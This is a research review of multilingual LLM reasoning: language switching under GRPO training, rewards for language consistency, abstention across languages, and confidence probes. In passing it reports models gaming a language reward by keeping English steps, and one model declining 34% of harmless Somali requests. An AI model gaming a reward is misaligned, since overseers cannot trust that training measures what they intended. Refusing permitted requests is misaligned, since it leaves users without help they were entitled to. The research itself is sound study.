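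English words in a successful attempt may not have contributed to its success. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same score, so training could make language mixing more common just because it often occurs alongside something useful, such as longer reasoning.

R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME competition problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. It also sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one reasoning trace. DeepSeek attributes this mixing to the large amount of both languages in the base model's training text.

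### Switching at each stage of training

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, looked for the stage of training at which mixing appears. They tested models from two families on MATH500, a set of 500 school and early university maths problems, in Chinese and in English. The table shows the results for the Chinese versions. "Assistant tuning" means training on good example responses and human preferences.

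| Model | Latest kind of training | Problems with a switch | Tokens between switches | Text not in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Base model | 14.8% | 668 | 1.42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Assistant tuning | 8.8% | 1,987 | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Verifiable rewards | 77.4% | 217 | 4.28% |
| QwQ-32B | Verifiable rewards | 29.2% | 586 | 0.48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Assistant tuning | 8.4% | 3,575 | 0.08% |
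| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Verifiable rewards | 10.9% | 7,049 | 0.82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Verifiable and language rewards | 27.1% | 688 | 0.38% |

On the English versions, none of these models switched in more than 0.6% of problems.

Li and colleagues conclude that training with verifiable rewards is the main trigger for language switching. The Qwen family fits this well, but R1-Zero does not, even though it best isolates the effect of such rewards. DeepSeek skipped assistant tuning for R1-Zero and rewarded only right answers and format, yet the model switched on hardly more problems than DeepSeek-V3, and less often per token. DeepSeek-R1 switched on more problems than R1-Zero despite an extra reward for keeping to one language. The researchers suggest that their use of greedy decoding may explain why their results differ from DeepSeek's own account. They call their conclusion preliminary because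 the models differ in more than this one training stage.

They examined the mechanism more closely by testing one small model, Tina-Open-RS1, at successive points in its GRPO training, this time on problems in English.

| Training step | Responses that mix languages | Average score, mixed | Average score, one language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 0.438 | 0.281 |
| 400 | 65.6% | 0.524 | 0.386 |
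| 600 | 57.8% | 0.662 | 0.407 |
| 800 | 73.4% | 0.681 | 0.441 |
| 1,200 | 85.9% | 0.555 | 0.611 |
| 1,800 | 100% | 0.688 | – |

Up to step 800, responses that mixed languages scored higher than those in a single language, as the hypothesis predicts. At step 1,200 they scored lower, although the paper says they consistently did better. Mixing still spread to every response. The reversal may be noise, because the percentages are all multiples of 1/64 and each row may therefore be based on as few as 64 responses. If so, only nine responses at step 1,200 were in a single language.

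### Four kinds of switch

Li and colleagues read the output of QwQ-32B-Preview and found four patterns:

- **Short phrases.** In a Chinese sentence about dividing by zero, the model wrote "undefined", which is one token in English and two in Chinese. This was the most common pattern.
- **Technical terms.** It used English for names such as "Pythagorean identity".
- **Set formats.** It wrote "wait a minute" before checking a step, or "Final Answer" before the result.
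- **Full switches when stuck.** After writing in Chinese that the problem might contain a mistake, it continued in English with "perhaps the problem is to show that...".

Only full switches resemble the popular explanation, because the model changed language just after writing that something might be wrong. These switches mostly appeared on harder problems, which the model often failed to solve even after switching. The researchers did not measure the model's confidence at these points, so its wording is the only sign of doubt. The other three patterns don't require doubt about the answer. For example, a model can be confident that a quantity is undefined and still use the English word "undefined".

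The paper also says that the model mixes languages more as problems get harder, but the evidence is indirect. Harder MATH500 problems had longer responses, and longer responses had slightly more switches per token and a larger share of English. The paper doesn't compare responses of the same length to easy and hard problems, so length alone could again explain the pattern.

### Keeping a model in one language

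Li and colleagues tested whether switching helps by blocking English words while QwQ-32B-Preview worked on the Chinese version of MATH500. Accuracy fell 5.6 percentage points from 90.6%, a net loss of about 28 of the 500 problems. A drop this large is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0017).

The opposite was true on 118 fill-in-the-blank maths questions from the Gaokao, China's college entrance exam, where the model was more accurate when it could write only Chinese. It also did better on the Chinese versions than on the English ones, 87.7% against 84.3%, probably because most text about Gaokao questions is in Chinese. The model still tended to switch to English, even though it was less accurate in English on these questions.

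Blocking words can itself harm the model's reasoning, as the paper acknowledges. If the model's most probable next word is "undefined", the software makes it take a less probable one, and the reasoning may suffer even if Chinese suits the problem well. A similar block badly shortened the reasoning in the retrieval experiments described earlier. Part of the 5.6-point loss may therefore come from the blocking. But the same block raised accuracy on the Gaokao, so this side effect isn't always large enough to matter.

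### Predicting which switches help

Li and colleagues also tested switches one at a time. At a single position, they either blocked a switch the model was about to make or forced one where it would have stayed in the same language, then let the model finish. They call a switch beneficial if the model reaches the right answer only with the switch, and harmful if the model reaches it only without the switch.

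In 2,670 tests on the Gaokao questions, switching languages helped in 14%, hurt in 10%, and made no difference to whether the answer was right in 76%. Some of these effects probably have nothing to do with language, because changing any word early in a long derivation can change its result. Replacing a Chinese word with a Chinese synonym at the same positions would show how many of the effects come from changing the word alone.

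The researchers forced switches at positions where the model was undecided between the two languages, which they measured as

H = (p_en + p_ch) × H(p_en′, p_ch′)

Here p_en and p_ch are the probabilities of English and Chinese at that position, and the primed versions are those probabilities rescaled to add up to 1. If each language has a probability of 0.4, the result is 0.8 bits. This measures token-level confidence, but the researchers used it to choose positions, not to test whether low confidence causes switching.

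They then trained a probe, a small network that reads the model's internal activations, to predict whether a switch would help. During generation, they used its predictions to block switches likely to be harmful and force ones likely to be beneficial. Average accuracy over five random splits of the data rose by 1.62 points on MATH500 and 2.92 points on the Gaokao questions.

These gains are very small in absolute terms. Each Gaokao test set had about 24 questions, so 2.92 points is less than one extra right answer per split. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a probe trained on Gaokao questions gained 3.33 points, which is one problem. That probe also helped more on MATH500 than one trained on MATH500 (3.00 points against 1.62), which would be odd if the probes had learned much about particular kinds of problem. The results are encouraging, but they don't establish that a model's activations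 reliably show which switches will help.

### Accuracy that rises as the language changes

Shafique and Marchisio found that some models' language consistency collapsed from one difficulty level to the next on the PolyMath tests. Between low- and medium-difficulty Swahili problems, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's thinking-language consistency fell from 89.9% to 1.9%, while its accuracy rose from 4.5% to 35.7%. In Telugu, its accuracy rose from 22.9% to 41.9%. They suggest that the model solved more problems because it switched to a language in which it reasons better.

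But the problems also changed from word problems to mostly formulas. A model that reads Swahili badly could misunderstand a word problem but still solve an equation. Accuracy would then rise even if the language of the reasoning made no difference.

Researchers can avoid this difficulty by giving a model the same problems and changing only the language it reasons in. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* did this with several models. The table shows accuracy on MATH500 for Qwen2.5-7B after further training on English reasoning traces. The model scored 90.2% when the questions were in English.

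| Language of the question | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in the question's language |
|---|---|---|
| French | 89.6% | 67.2% |
| Telugu | 74.2% | 9.4% |
| Swahili | 50.4% | 0.2% |

This evidence supports both explanations of the Swahili result. The model scored much higher on the same problems when it reasoned in English. Even then, it scored 40 points lower on Swahili questions than on English ones, so it also had trouble understanding Swahili. A researcher could separate the two explanations in the PolyMath result by having the DeepSeek model reason in English on the low-level Swahili problems.

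The advantage of English depends on training and on the length of the reasoning. When reasoning in Telugu, Qwen3-8B-Base solved 3.3% of AIME problems after training on 20,000 English traces, but 15.3% after training on 1,000 traces translated into Telugu. On the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-ProX, where traces are much shorter, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B did better reasoning in Chinese or French than in English.

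Some of the loss in other languages also comes from failures to produce usable text. Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted wrong answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B by their main mistake. Endless repetition and formatting failures accounted for 11.3% of the wrong answers when the DeepSeek model reasoned in the question's language, and 0.7% when it reasoned in English.

### Switches that did not lead to right answers

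In those comparisons, the researchers chose the reasoning language, but in the same study some models also switched languages against instructions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had extra pretraining on English and Chinese maths, often wrote a few coherent sentences in French, Afrikaans or Swahili before switching to English. Most of its answers were still wrong after the switch, and the researchers concluded that switching did not improve its reasoning.

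A further comparison is possible if the paper's accuracy figures for switched responses cover only those responses and come from the AIME problems used to measure compliance. The third column below is calculated from the share of responses that stayed in the language and the share of all responses that were both correct and in that language.

| Language | Responses that stayed in it | Accuracy of those | Accuracy of switched responses | Accuracy when told to reason in English |
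|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 34.0% | 8.8% | 15.6% | 38.0% |
| Afrikaans | 29.3% | 4.5% | 13.6% | 36.3% |
| Swahili | 34.0% | 0% | 5% | 8.3% |

On this reading, responses that switched languages were right more often than those that stayed in the original language, although most were still wrong. This doesn't prove switching helped, because the model may have switched on different problems from those where it didn't. But it does show that low accuracy after switching isn't evidence against a benefit. In French and Afrikaans, switching partway was also much less successful than reasoning in English from the start, perhaps because the model had made mistakes before it switched.

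Models can also switch to a language other than English. When told to reason in Japanese, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B kept to it in only 25.3% of its responses and often mixed in Chinese. Those responses were also mostly wrong.

### Comparing different models

In *UrduBench*, Shafique, Mehboob and colleagues (2026) argue that keeping to one language helps reasoning. They tested eight models on school word problems in Urdu and recorded how often the final answer was entirely in Urdu.

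| Model | Accuracy | Answers in Urdu |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 80.4% | 100.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 73.6% | 99.6% |
| Falcon-H1 7B | 72.4% | 89.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 64.0% | 98.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 59.2% | 82.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 58.4% | 98.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.6% | 100.0% |

The most accurate and least accurate models both answered entirely in Urdu. Falcon-H1 had the third-highest accuracy but the second-lowest consistency. Across all eight models, the correlation between accuracy and consistency is only about 0.16, and it becomes slightly negative without the DeepSeek model.

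Even a strong correlation between a model's maths accuracy in a language and its ability to keep writing in that language would be weak evidence that one affects the other. Training a model on more Urdu text, for example, will probably improve both. The observation by Li and colleagues that better reasoning models mix languages more has the same problem, because those models also had different training and wrote longer traces. Experiments that vary only the reasoning language within one model are much more informative than either comparison.

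### What it costs to reward one language

If switching helps, then training a model not to switch should lower its accuracy. DeepSeek tried this when it trained DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero. It added a reward for the share of words in the reasoning trace that were in the target language:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the trace

A reasoning trace with 180 Chinese words out of 200 gets a language reward of 0.9 on a Chinese question. DeepSeek added this reward directly to the others. If a right answer is worth 1 point and both responses have the correct format, a right answer reasoned entirely in English gets the same total as a wrong answer reasoned entirely in Chinese.

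*DeepSeek-R1* reports that the language reward slightly lowered performance, a loss DeepSeek accepted because people found the traces easier to read. This loss is weak evidence that mixing languages helps reasoning, though it is often cited as such. DeepSeek measured it on a much smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The reward kept that model's traces consistent in language and slightly lowered its programming scores, but its maths scores stayed about the same.

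More recent experiments found larger costs in maths and ways to reduce them. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, trained two Qwen3 base models to reason in French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai. Their method moves the model out of English gradually:

1. They translate 30% of the steps in English traces into the target language and train the model on the mixed traces.
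2. They begin reinforcement learning with a low target, at least 10% of steps in the target language.
3. Every 40 training steps, they check the correct, properly formatted responses. If at least 90% of them meet the target, they raise it by 10 points, up to a maximum of 95%.

A wrong answer in the correct format earns 0.1, a right one earns 1, and a right one that also meets the language target earns 1.1. The model therefore can never gain by giving up a right answer to meet the language target.

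The next table compares this with two other kinds of reinforcement learning on MMATH, a set of competition and MATH500 problems in ten languages. The plain language reward adds 0.1 for a response in the right language. The figures are averages over the five languages.

| Base model | Reward | Accuracy | Reasoning steps in the question's language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Right answers only | 32.9% | 1.0% |
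| Qwen3-4B | Plain language reward | 26.8% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | Gradual method | 33.0% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Right answers only | 40.0% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Plain language reward | 31.8% | 98.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Gradual method | 38.3% | 97.6% |

The plain language reward lowered accuracy by 6 to 8 points, and the gradual method reduced that loss to between zero and 2. So most of the loss came from the way the model learned to stay in the language, and little from a lasting need for English. The gradual method also started from different training examples, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the method. Korean still lost 5 points in the larger model.

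With the plain language reward, the 8B model's accuracy on English questions fell from 46.1% to 39.8%, even though the reward didn't discourage English there. So the accuracy loss in other languages can't all come from giving up English.

The plain reward also makes successes rare early in training. GRPO gets no training signal from a question if every attempt at it earns the same reward. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem while reasoning in Thai. The chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁶, or about 28%, so most such questions provide no signal. If the chance per attempt were 20%, the chance of at least one success would be 97%.

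Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LANG*, address this by giving the model the beginning of a solution written in the question's language by a stronger model. The share of the solution it sees falls during training according to

share = ½ (1 + cos(π t / T))

where t is the current training step and T is the step at which the hints end. The model starts with the whole solution, sees half of it midway and finishes with none. Languages in which it rarely succeeds keep their hints for longer. An earlier version that never removed the hints did worse in testing, because the model had come to depend on them.

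Fan and colleagues measured the share of MMATH responses that were both correct and entirely in the question's language. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 6.0% before training and only 3.3% after training on correct answers alone, because it almost always reasoned in English. A language reward raised the score to 26.3%, and the hints raised it to 28.6%. Training on correct answers alone did slightly raise the 3B version's score, from 5.6% to 7.3%.

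Models can also exploit language rewards. Wang and colleagues found that when the reward depends on the language of the whole response, a model can earn it while still writing some steps in English. For French, one method using such a reward led the 4B model to write 80.4% of its steps in the language, but only 10.1% of its responses were both correct and at least 90% French.

### Switching in the trace and in the answer

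Nearly all the evidence that switching languages helps concerns the reasoning trace. A reasoning model has usually solved the problem by the time it starts its final answer, so changing the language of the answer can't help much. An operator could therefore let a model reason in English and still expect it to answer in Swahili. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking came close to doing this on PolyMath, but the two models that Shafique and Marchisio allowed to choose their reasoning language often answered in the wrong language.

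Users who can't read English can't check the working in an English trace. Accuracy figures can also overstate how well a model serves users who read only the answer, because a scoring program that looks for the right number will accept it in a response written in any language. When the DeepSeek model's accuracy in Swahili rose to 35.7%, only 1.6% of its final answers were in Swahili, so at most 1.6% of its responses were both correct and in the language the user asked for.

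## How often models decline to answer in different languages

In most tests, models rarely declined to answer in any language and gave wrong answers instead. If the popular explanation is right, models should decline more often on harder questions and in languages they know less well. They did decline more often on obscure facts, but the rates differed more between models than between languages.

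### Medical questions in nine languages

*HealMed* (2026) measured how often four commercial models refused open-ended medical questions. Each model gave 3,600 responses, 400 in each of nine languages. A response counted as a refusal only if the model explicitly declined and gave no substantive information. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of refusals.

| Language | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | o4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
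|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, German and Spanish | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Portuguese | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Japanese | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Chinese | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Thai | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Swahili | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Zulu | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 16 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

GPT-4o refused 0.44% of the time overall, but 1.5% of the time in Swahili and 2.0% in Zulu. Those two languages account for 14 of its 16 refusals but only 800 of its 3,600 responses. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even if some of the Swahili and Zulu refusals were to the same questions.

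There were too few refusals for finer comparisons. Eight refusals in 400 responses are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 4%, so the difference between Swahili and Zulu could be due to chance. Even zero refusals in 400 responses are compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.75%. The newer models almost never refused, and their three refusals show no pattern.

Some of GPT-4o's refusals may also have been safety refusals, since the questions are medical and HealMed warns that company policies may have affected refusal rates. HealMed did not compare easy and hard questions. It also left GPT-4o out of its main tests, so we can't compare how often the model refused with how often it was wrong.

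Other failures were much more common than refusals. In a test of ten models on the open-ended questions, 17.0% of Swahili responses and 30.9% of Zulu responses were in the wrong language or mixed languages, though some of the mixing may have been legitimate code-switching. The share of responses scoring below 3 out of 5 was 10.3% in English, 47.2% in Swahili and 59.7% in Zulu. The four models in the refusal table probably had fewer such failures, because eight of the ten models tested here were open or specialised medical models, which did worse in these languages than the two commercial ones.

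### When the prompt allows a model to decline

Models might decline more often if told they can. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* tested this with three commercial models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) and two open ones (Qwen 3.5 397B and Llama 4 Maverick). The tasks covered 203 languages and included writing short stories, holding a language lesson, translating and writing code. The story and translation prompts included an instruction to reply "unable to perform this task" if the model couldn't do the task.

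The models typically attempted over 94% of the tasks, and often over 98%, but the results were frequently poor. The share of working programs ranged from 59.4% for Qwen to 85.5% for Claude. Only the two open models, Llama and Qwen, regularly refused the story and conversation tasks.

These are averages, so the rates could differ widely between languages. A 6% refusal rate could mean that a model declined 6% of requests in every language, or that it declined every request in about 12 of the 203 languages and none in the others.

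The researchers also had the models write longer texts in 141 languages and checked which language each text was in. All five models did very well in the languages with the most text available for training. The table shows the results for the two groups of languages with the least available text, alongside the models' statements about which languages they support.

| Model | Languages in all 20 of its lists | Languages in at least one list | "Yes" when asked about one of these | Long texts in the right language, fewest resources | Long texts in the right language, second-fewest |
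|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 25 | 134 | 99.5% | 73.9% | 88.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33 | 140 | 88.9% | 86.8% | 90.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 9 | 17 | 95.6% | 89.3% | 90.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1 | 134 | 64.0% | 69.6% | 86.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 7 | 35 | 70.0% | 76.5% | 71.3% |

The first two columns of figures count only languages in which the model then wrote a sentence that language-identification software recognised. On genuine text, the software gave exactly the right label to only 90.0% of samples in the group with the fewest resources and 88.5% in the next group. Gemini's scores are therefore about as high as the test can measure, while GPT-5.4's 73.9% probably reflects errors by the model.

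The lists also changed with the wording of the request. Across 20 versions of the same request, Llama 4 Maverick named 134 languages it could write, but only English appeared every time. Gemini named the fewest languages and did best in the group of languages with the fewest resources. One apparent denial came from a faulty question that used a database code, "Q34057", instead of the name Tagalog. GPT-5.4 answered no when asked whether it could write or speak "Q34057", then translated a Tagalog sentence correctly.

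Llama and Qwen were the most likely to deny knowing a language they could write, and the only models that regularly refused the story and conversation tasks. This fits the earlier suggestion that a model may decline because it wrongly denies knowing the language, but five models are too few to establish this. Such a refusal would depend on the language of the request, even if the question was easy.

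### More unsupported answers in Icelandic

Models can make more mistakes in a language without declining more often. In *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, Thoresen and Smart (2026) gave five models questions, each with a Wikipedia article containing the answer. They used a small classifier to find words in each reply that the article did not support.

| Language | Replies with unsupported content, smallest model | Replies with unsupported content, other four models |
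|---|---|---|
| English | 7% | 1–3% |
| German | 17% | 4–6% |
| Danish | 52% | 8–13% |
| Icelandic | 60% | 18–27% |

The models therefore gave far more unsupported answers in Icelandic than in English, even though they didn't need to know the facts in advance. Thoresen and Smart warn that the classifier may flag too many words in languages with less training data, which could exaggerate the gap. Its accuracy was about 90% in both Danish and German.

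The study did not count how often the models declined, so its results don't show whether abstention also rose in Icelandic, only that any increase was too small to prevent a large rise in unsupported answers.

### Obscure facts

Some factual benchmarks count "not attempted" separately from wrong answers, so readers can see whether models decline more on harder questions. *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) did this for 12 models in Hungarian, Czech, Serbian, Russian, Chinese, Korean, Thai, Arabic and Vietnamese. GPT-4o wrote the questions from Wikipedia articles, and native speakers checked them.

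The 1,306 general questions, such as one in Chinese about the capital of Lombardy, come from articles that exist in many languages. The 841 local questions come from articles that exist in only one language, such as a Vietnamese question about which city the commune of Đắk Rơ Wa belongs to. The table gives averages over the nine languages for six of the models.

| Model | General: right | General: not attempted | General: wrong | Local: right | Local: not attempted | Local: wrong |
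|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.9% | 0.7% | 9.4% | 34.2% | 19.1% | 46.7% |
| o1-mini | 79.8% | 3.9% | 16.3% | 15.7% | 42.3% | 42.0% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 72.5% | 10.6% | 17.0% | 13.4% | 56.6% | 30.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 75.7% | 1.2% | 23.1% | 19.0% | 16.6% | 64.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83.5% | 0.5% | 16.0% | 23.1% | 3.9% | 73.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.1% | 0.4% | 8.5% | 30.5% | 2.0% | 67.5% |

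All 12 models left more local questions unattempted than general ones. This is the clearest evidence that abstention rises with difficulty in languages other than English. The difference appeared even though the prompt asked for the model's "best guess", which probably reduced abstention.

The increase depended heavily on the model. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 got similar shares of the local questions right, but GPT-4o left nearly ten times as many unattempted. Some increase is expected because the models got fewer local questions right, so a fairer measure is the share of "not attempted" among the questions a model failed to get right. This share rose from 7% on general questions to 29% on local ones for GPT-4o, but fell from 5% to 3% for DeepSeek-R1.

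Abstention rates don't track the amount of training text in each language. GPT-4o left 24.6% of local questions unattempted in Russian and 24.2% in Chinese, compared with 19.2% in Thai and 8.7% in Vietnamese. Each language has its own local questions, and the Russian set has only 57, so these gaps may reflect the questions more than the language. On general questions, GPT-4o left fewer than 3% unattempted in every language.

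"Not attempted" is also broader than abstention. Jiang and colleagues, like *Chinese SimpleQA* (2024), a similar benchmark in Chinese, apply it to any reply that neither contains the full answer nor contradicts it, so a vague or unfinished reply can count. This may be why QwQ-Plus had 42.3% of the general questions marked "not attempted", while the related model QwQ-32B had only 0.6%.

### The same questions in Korean and English

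To isolate the effect of language, researchers have to ask the same questions in more than one language. For *KoSimpleQA*, Ko, Chae and colleagues (2025) wrote 938 questions about Korean culture and then translated them into English. Their stricter definition of "not attempted" counts vague replies as wrong, along with false claims that no record exists.

In a test of 21 models in Korean, each model left between 0.0% and 9.3% of the questions unattempted. Gemma 3 27B attempted every question and got 71.7% wrong. Models from Korean developers left an average of 4.2% unattempted, compared with 0.7% for the multilingual models. Models built mainly for one language may therefore decline more in that language, although both rates are low.

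The next table shows what happened when the questions were in English. Three of the models can either answer directly or reason first.

| Model | Reasons first | Korean: right | Korean: not attempted | English: right | English: not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCX SEED-14B | No | 31.6% | 6.1% | 8.5% | 44.9% |
| HCX SEED-14B | Yes | 34.0% | 1.6% | 15.3% | 0.6% |
| EXAONE 4.0-32B | No | 17.2% | 1.2% | 14.9% | 1.7% |
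| EXAONE 4.0-32B | Yes | 16.1% | 0.9% | 15.3% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | No | 10.5% | 1.0% | 14.5% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 12.5% | 1.0% | 14.9% | 2.1% |

When answering directly, all three models and Llama 3.1 70B declined more often in English than in Korean, the opposite of what we would expect if models generally declined more outside English. The difference was large for Llama and the Korean model HCX SEED-14B, and small for the other two. English was HCX SEED-14B's weaker language on these questions, so its result fits the idea that models decline more in languages where they know less. Llama and Qwen3-32B don't fit that idea, because both got more questions right in English and still declined more often, although Qwen3-32B's difference was only about six questions.

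When HCX SEED-14B reasoned before answering, it almost stopped abstaining in English. Its share of right answers rose by 6.8 percentage points, but its share of wrong answers rose by 37.5 points, from 46.6% to 84.1%. This suggests that it probably couldn't answer most of the questions it had declined, and that reasoning mainly led it to answer them wrongly.

Ko and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning, training to refuse, decoding and the mix of languages in the training text could all contribute to the differences.

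### When a warning reverses the pattern

Prompt wording can change which language has more abstentions. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) gave models solvable and unsolvable maths problems in English, French and Greek. Models should decline only the unsolvable ones.

With a standard prompt, most models rarely abstained, but two Qwen3 models abstained about 25% of the time. Both declined fewer solvable problems by mistake in Greek than in English, and identified more of the unsolvable ones.

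When the researchers then used a prompt that warned of unsolvable problems, every model abstained much more often, and the Qwen3 models now mistakenly declined solvable problems more often in French and Greek than in English. Testing only one of these prompts would have given a misleading answer about whether Qwen3 declines more outside English.

The researchers suggest that adapting a model to a language makes it more likely to abstain in that language, which increases both correct and mistaken abstentions. That pattern appeared with the warning, but with the standard prompt, Llama-Krikri-8B, a version of Llama adapted for Greek, barely abstained.

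### Counts that mix refusals with other failures

Some apparent differences in abstention come from how researchers count. *Kaleidoscope* (Salazar, Fernández Burda and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 20,911 multiple-choice exam questions in 18 languages, and just over half the questions include an image. Its format error rate is the share of questions without a valid answer, whether the model gave no choice, chose an option that doesn't exist or refused to answer. A response that reaches the right answer but doesn't mark a choice therefore counts the same as a refusal.

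Salazar and colleagues found that unanswered questions were concentrated in lower-resource languages and non-Latin scripts. They suggest tokenisation, too little training data and difficulty connecting images with text as likely causes. None of these causes requires the model to detect that its confidence is low.

Images also make the languages hard to compare. GPT-4o's format error rate was 10.5% on questions with images and 1.7% on text-only ones. All the Telugu and Nepali questions have images, so error rates in those languages would probably be higher even if language made no difference.

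We can partly remove this problem for Pangea-7B, a small open model. It had almost no format errors on text-only questions, so nearly all its format errors must come from questions with images. Of the 1,000 image questions in each language, Pangea failed to give a valid answer to about 45% in Telugu, 16% in Persian, 13% in Hindi and 12.5% in Serbian. The large gap between Telugu and the other languages remains, but it could reflect harder exams or formatting trouble.

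Format error rates can also include sensible replies. When Salazar and colleagues replaced the images with random ones, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's format error rate rose from 0.04% to 3.12%, partly because the model sometimes pointed out that the image didn't match the question. When they removed the images, it still almost always answered.

Models also left many English questions unanswered, mostly about health, which Salazar and colleagues attribute to company policies. Safety refusals often become rarer in low-resource languages, so a rate that combines them with other refusals can hide opposite trends. *SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) found that four small open models refused 83% to 100% of harmful requests in English but only 5% to 60% in Somali, while one of them, Aya-23-8B, declined 34% of harmless Somali requests.

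## Whether low confidence leads a model to decline in other languages

Low confidence can make a model abstain only if the model has some signal that it doesn't know the answer, the signal affects whether it answers, and the model puts the result into words. Researchers have found usable signals in many languages, but there is much less evidence that models act on them outside English. What a model writes about its certainty often reflects the conventions of the language more than the signal.

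### Signals inside the model

A probe can show whether a model's activations contain information about what it knows. In *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate questions with a true premise, such as "When did OpenAI release ChatGPT?", from questions with a false one, such as "When did Google release ChatGPT?". GPT-4o translated the English questions into seven Asian languages, and linguists checked the translations. The probes used the activations at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything.

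At the layer of Qwen2.5-7B where probes transferred best between languages, a probe trained on English questions was right 89% of the time in English and 79% in Khmer, a low-resource language. Guessing would score about 50%, because each question has a counterpart with the opposite premise.

Much of that loss comes from an offset between languages. To correct it, Xiao and colleagues averaged the activations for each language and shifted one language by the difference, for example:

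x′ = x + (μ_English − μ_Khmer)

Here x is the activation for a Khmer question and each μ is the average activation for a language. The shift improved transfer considerably, and a fuller linear mapping, computed from translated pairs of questions, nearly closed the gap. In Qwen2.5-14B, a probe trained on Malay classified 88% of Khmer questions correctly after such a mapping. The activations for Khmer questions therefore contain the information, but a detector built for English partly misses it.

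A model can reject the question about Google because it knows who released ChatGPT, so spotting a false premise isn't quite the same as not knowing. The researchers found a similar structure for questions about invented people and things in five languages, which comes closer to supporting the popular explanation.

Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, tested something closer still, whether a probe can predict that the model's own answer is wrong. They trained it on French questions only and then used it in five other languages. The probe computes

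p = σ(v · h + b)

where h is a weighted average of the hidden states from all layers, v and b are learned, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1.

The next table shows results for Qwen3 8B in four of the languages, with the probe reading the last token of the answer. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

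ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |average confidence in group b − accuracy in group b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. If a model gives 100 answers at 60% confidence and 40 are right, its ECE is 0.20.

| Language | Accuracy of the model | AUROC, French probe | AUROC, probe trained on that language | ECE, French probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 18% | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.12 |
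| Spanish | 18% | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| Polish | 16% | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| English | 26% | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.22 |

In Spanish, the French probe ranked answers almost as well as a probe trained on Spanish, but its calibration was clearly worse than in French. If a developer reused the French cut-off for declining in Spanish, the model would still decline the weaker answers first, but it might decline far too many or too few.

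A baseline that ignored the answers and estimated confidence from overall accuracy had an average ECE of 0.04, better than any in the table, but its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance. Like Grimbly's hypothetical model, it was well calibrated but could not help decide which questions to decline.

### The language of the confidence check

Many systems measure confidence by asking the model whether its answer is true. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, point out that this involves three languages: those of the question, the answer and the checking instruction. They varied all three independently across six languages and ten open models. The confidence score is

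P(True) = σ(ℓ_True − ℓ_False)

where each ℓ is the highest logit among the spellings of that word. If the logit for "True" is 1 higher than for "False", the score is 0.73.

Changing only the language of the checking instruction, with the answers unchanged, moved expected calibration error (ECE) by up to 0.04. This is small compared with the average ECE, which ranged from 0.27 to 0.37 depending on the benchmark. On two of the three benchmarks, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better when the model was asked to answer in the same language as the question or the check, but calibration didn't improve.

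A reply in the wrong language might therefore also have a less informative confidence score. The study can't establish this, because it compares the languages requested, and human reviewers found that only 61.4% of a sample of answers were in the requested language. When English was requested, only 34.0% were.

Poor scoring can also hide the need to abstain. On MMMLU, one of the benchmarks, the accuracy gap between English and Hindi questions was 19.8 points under exact matching of the chosen option, but would have been 3.8 points under an automated judge. Someone who used the judge's labels to set a cut-off for abstaining would think the model's Hindi answers were much more reliable than they were. The 19.8-point gap may overstate the model's weakness in Hindi, since reviewers found major defects in 38 of 144 sampled MMMLU translations across the six languages.

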